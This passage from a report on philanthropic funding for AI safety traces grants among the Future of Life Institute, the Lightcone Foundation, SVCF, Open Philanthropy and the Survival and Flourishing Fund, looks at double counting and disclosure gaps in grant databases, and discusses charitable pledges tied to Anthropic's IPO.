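The Lightcone Foundation was also unusually open about what it did at SVCF. It reported that it had set up a donor-advised fund there and that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed, which confirms both the donor and the adviser. But it gave the fund's purpose only as charitable work in support of its own mission, and SVCF does not report which grants came from the account, so the money cannot be traced beyond SVCF.

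#### A possible lead

There is one lead worth checking. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed FLI as a source for four recommendations totalling $1,548,000:

| Organisation | Receiving charity | FLI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Founders Pledge | $769,000 |
| The Future Society | The Future Society | $365,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | BERI | $252,000 |
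| AI Impacts | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $162,000 |

None of these payments is among the grants that Kindora lists from FLI's returns. FLI gave BERI $365,000 in 2024, the same amount as the recommendation for The Future Society, but that grant was for BERI's collaboration with a Berkeley research centre, so matching on amount alone would link two unrelated grants.

If these groups received the money, another organisation may have paid it on FLI's behalf. The money could have come through the Lightcone Foundation's account at SVCF, another account or another sponsor. If SVCF's Schedule I for 2023 or 2024 listed $365,000 to The Future Society and $162,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SVCF would be the likely route, but it would still be unclear which account the money came from. For now, no grant to a working charity can be matched to the Lightcone Foundation's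 $10 million.

#### Later gifts to SVCF

The Lightcone Foundation has since given SVCF another $8.5 million and $2.25 million, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. FLI also granted SVCF $10 million for work supporting FLI's mission. That grant probably dates from 2021, because Kindora groups it with two others and Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts three grants for that year. The two $10 million gifts to SVCF came from related organisations and had almost the same stated purpose, so someone cleaning up a database could easily delete one as a duplicate.

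In these records, FLI and the Lightcone Foundation gave SVCF a total of about $33.2 million. Only the $2.47 million grant, about 7 percent of the total, came with named beneficiaries.

### Double counting and old filings

One sum of money can look like several gifts when it passes between organizations. FLI moved $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation in 2022. The Lightcone Foundation gave $21.05 million back in 2024, which was almost all of the contributions FLI received that year. FLI gave $2.47 million to SVCF, which was supposed to pass it on to Encode and the others.

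If SVCF did so, a database that added up every grant would count that $2.47 million four times, as nearly $9.9 million of giving. The same overcounting can happen every year that the Lightcone Foundation funds FLI. In 2025 the foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, more than 99 percent of FLI's revenue, according to Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* (2026). A funding map can avoid overcounting by including only the payments that reach the groups doing the work in its total, and showing the earlier transfers as the route the money took.

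Grant databases can also attach the wrong year to a payment. Kindora dates the Lightcone Foundation's 2022 gift to SVCF to 2025, and its 2024 grant to FLI to 2026. Someone using these dates to look for later grants in SVCF's returns would search the wrong years. Kindora's profile also describes FLI's grant programmes as the Lightcone Foundation's own. The original returns are the only reliable source for the dates, payers and recipients of grants.

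Even correct filings are out of date by the time most people read them. A charity whose financial year ends in December can, with an extension, file its return as late as the following November, and databases take time to add it. As of December 2026, ProPublica's newest figures for SVCF are for 2023, and Grantable's are for 2024. A group that appears to depend on SVCF may since have lost that support or found a new funder.

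Funders' own lists are more current than tax returns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round. About $3 million of the recommendations name BERI as the receiving charity, but only about a fifth of that is for BERI's general support or its own collaboration with a Berkeley research centre. These payments may not appear in tax returns until late 2027 or later.

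But these lists can change, and some are incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published two versions of its 2026 list that name different receiving charities for the same research grant, so a later search under the wrong name could miss the payment. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* covers only some of FLI's institutional grants that year, so FLI may have made a grant that the page doesn't list.

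## What have Open Philanthropy and other funders disclosed, and what is missing?

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published much more about its AI safety grants than US tax law requires. The grantmaker's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

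Open Philanthropy's public grant records list the recipient, amount, date and purpose of each grant. Some early records also include pages on the reasons for the grant, doubts about it and conflicts of interest.

### The 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute

In 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it, and nearly 300 did. Open Philanthropy thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, so it added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total.

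GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the reasons for the grant. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had created Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A programme officer, Howie Lempel, reviewed the first applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. In late June, its representatives attended the meeting where a panel chose the winners. FLI had to spend Musk's donation evenly over three years, which would have made it almost impossible to use the whole budget if any one- or two-year projects won. The extra money also got around this restriction.

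Open Philanthropy criticised FLI in the same document. FLI was asking for money while also advising on how to spend it, and Open Philanthropy felt that FLI had not always drawn enough attention to problems with the proposals. There were also far fewer very strong applications than FLI's estimate had implied.

The "Relationship disclosures" section covers conflicts of interest. Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the grant, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also submitted two. Its executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor had become a GiveWell analyst. Another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

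Few funders publish this much about their staff's friendships, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the friendships affected the decision. GiveWell does not mention anyone recusing themselves from it. At least one project from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was among the 37 winners, but GiveWell does not identify which winners depended on Open Philanthropy's money. FLI's staff reviewed the page before GiveWell published it.

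GiveWell published all this in August 2015, the month of the award. Readers of Open Philanthropy's website could wrongly conclude that it disclosed its early AI grants only years later, because it launched the site after making this grant. Open Philanthropy explains in a note on the grant's page that it built the page from material Good Ventures and GiveWell had already published.

The exact date when publication became systematic is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy's page for a $100,000 grant to FLI in March 2016 follows what looks like a standard format. It lists the category, recipient, amount and date, then gives the case for the grant, concerns about it and questions for later review. One concern was that FLI's planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons would probably not change much.

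### Who chose a grant and who paid for it

GiveWell wrote that Open Philanthropy "made" the $1,186,000 grant, Good Ventures wrote that Open Philanthropy "awarded" it, and Open Philanthropy's own website says it "recommended" the grant. "Recommended" is the most careful word, because Open Philanthropy may choose a grant that a separate legal body pays for. That body may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund (which supports policy advocacy and political campaigns) or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF).

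Good Ventures probably paid for the 2015 grant, since it included the grant in its own list, but the entry doesn't name the payer. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so its 2015 tax return should show whether it made the payment.

The payer of a more recent AI grant is easier to identify. Open Philanthropy lists a recommended grant of $3,000,000 over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. Kindora shows that the Action Fund reported giving $2,948,728 to the same group in its 2025 financial year. Both records give the purpose as general support, but the amounts differ by $51,272.

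The Action Fund's accounting probably explains the difference. The fund seems to report a multi-year grant at its present value first, which is slightly less than the full amount, and the rest later:

| Recipient | Reported in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California YIMBY | $2,977,361 | $22,639 | $3,000,000 |
| Open New York | $1,966,904 | $33,096 | $2,000,000 |

Both recipients are housing groups, and both totals are exact round numbers. If the AI grant follows the same pattern, a later return should show another $51,272 for Americans for Responsible Innovation. A researcher searching the returns for $3,000,000 would find nothing, and one counting entries would record two grants instead of one.

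Grants from the account at SVCF are harder to confirm because Open Philanthropy's entries for the grants above do not name the payer, and SVCF's return does not name the advisers. No document confirms that any of these grants came through SVCF.

### What the newer records leave out

Open Philanthropy wrote at length about its plans and doubts for the $100,000 grant in 2016. Its list entry for the $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation is two sentences long. It gives the amount, period and purpose, and describes the group as a nonprofit advocacy organisation focused on AI. The entry gives no reasons for the grant and mentions no conflicts of interest, so a reader can't tell whether there were none or whether Open Philanthropy did not list them.

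Funders have good reasons to write less. Long explanations take up staff time, and a small charity may struggle to raise money elsewhere if its largest funder has published doubts about it. Neither reason applies strongly to conflicts of interest, which a funder could describe in a few lines and which outsiders have little chance of discovering on their own.

It is also unclear which grants Coefficient Giving leaves off its public list and how long it takes to add the others. A group's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient Giving did not fund it.

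Along with its new name, Coefficient Giving introduced funds in which several philanthropists can pool their money, including one for AI called Navigating Transformative AI. A reader who sees a grant from one of these funds therefore cannot assume that all the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Longterm Wiki, an independent site that collects information about AI safety, preserves a March 2026 copy of Coefficient Giving's description of the funds in its entry *Open Philanthropy AI Grant Database*.

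A larger gap concerns the couple's early investment in Anthropic. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This addresses one conflict of interest, since the couple no longer gain if Anthropic's shares rise, but a nonprofit holding the shares would still have more to give away. Unless the nonprofit is named, outsiders cannot look up its tax return or check whether it funds groups that judge Anthropic's safety work. Even if it were named, readers would learn much less if it is a sponsor of donor-advised funds rather than a private foundation.

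### Moskovitz's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Moskovitz's money now also appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder in the fund's 2025 grant round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In its main 2026 round, the fund credits 70 of the 115 listed recommendations to both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

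The list gives a separate amount for each donor. Moskovitz's amounts total about $29.0 million and Tallinn's about $25.1 million, plus up to $9.0 million in matching pledges from Tallinn. Anyone who still treats all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants as Tallinn's money would wrongly credit him with Moskovitz's share, which is nearly half the round even if the matching pledges are counted in full.

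The entry for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how a database could count money twice. Tallinn's part is $104,000 and Moskovitz's is $542,000, for a total of $646,000. A database that gave each donor a row and copied the total into both would show $1,292,000. If Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures also listed Moskovitz's part as one of its own grants, a database that added that grant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total would show $1,188,000. It is unclear whether either lists it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not name the body that will pay Moskovitz's share.

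The same problem may arise with another new fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, announced the fund in 2026 with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants from other people's donations, so the same dollar could appear in three lists before it reached a researcher.

### Independent databases

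Databases that combine funders' lists save readers a lot of work, but they can also present uncertain funding as a firm total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list has $1,535,000 for the AI Futures Project, plus a $500,000 matching pledge. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* shows a single figure of $2M. If the project had raised nothing to match, that figure would overstate the grant by about a third.

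The site keeps the original wording in a notes field and marks the entry "Needs attention", so a careful reader can undo the merger unless they download only the amounts.

Longterm Wiki has flagged its own entry for Open Philanthropy's grant database as mislabelled, because the link leads to Coefficient Giving's page about its funds, which lists no individual grants. The entry still has a credibility rating of four out of five, which the site based on the publisher. That rating may be fair to Coefficient Giving, but it does not make the page a source for grants. The site's page modelling the shortage of AI safety researchers cites the entry.

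These errors would be easier to catch if databases had separate fields for who chose a grant, who paid it and who received it. The $3 million grant would then have Open Philanthropy in one field and the Action Fund in another, and a search for either would return the same row.

### The donors now arriving from Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, and much of the resulting wealth may go to charity. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. However, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and some may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

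The employees' gifts are firmer commitments. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion in stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

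Some of this giving will go through donor-advised funds. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy. It is unclear how much of the employees' stock will go into them, but a fifth of the $76 billion would exceed SVCF's total assets at the end of 2024. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects these younger donors to give quickly, but no law requires them to, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

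Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which lets it pay people directly as well as give to nonprofits. Such a company does not ordinarily file Form 990, so the public may learn about its grants only if Anthropic or the recipients announce them. Anthropic has promised more information about how it will run the fund but has not published a timetable for distributing the money.

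How much detail the public sees will depend on the route. US securities rules require a listed company's directors and senior officers to report gifts of its shares, usually within two business days, but they need not name the recipient. This requirement covers some of Anthropic's founders but few of its employees. The company's accounts can show the total cost of the matching programme, though a total does not identify any donor or recipient. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that prospective investors had already seen a large non-cash expense for charity.

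Disclosure matters especially for AI safety groups because some of them assess Anthropic's products or campaign for laws that would bind it. If an Anthropic employee funds such a group through a donor-advised fund, public tax returns will not show the connection. The group may be independent, but readers could not check this unless the group or the employee disclosed the gift.

Donors can easily disclose what they give through donor-advised funds. On November 10, 2026, the San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic had committed $50 million to a donor-advised fund there for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The announcement gives a deadline for the grants, the end of 2027, although the law does not require one. It also lists the first four recipients, which share $500,000 and include the SF-Marin Food Bank. None of the four works on AI safety, but a donor to an AI safety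 group could publish the same details.
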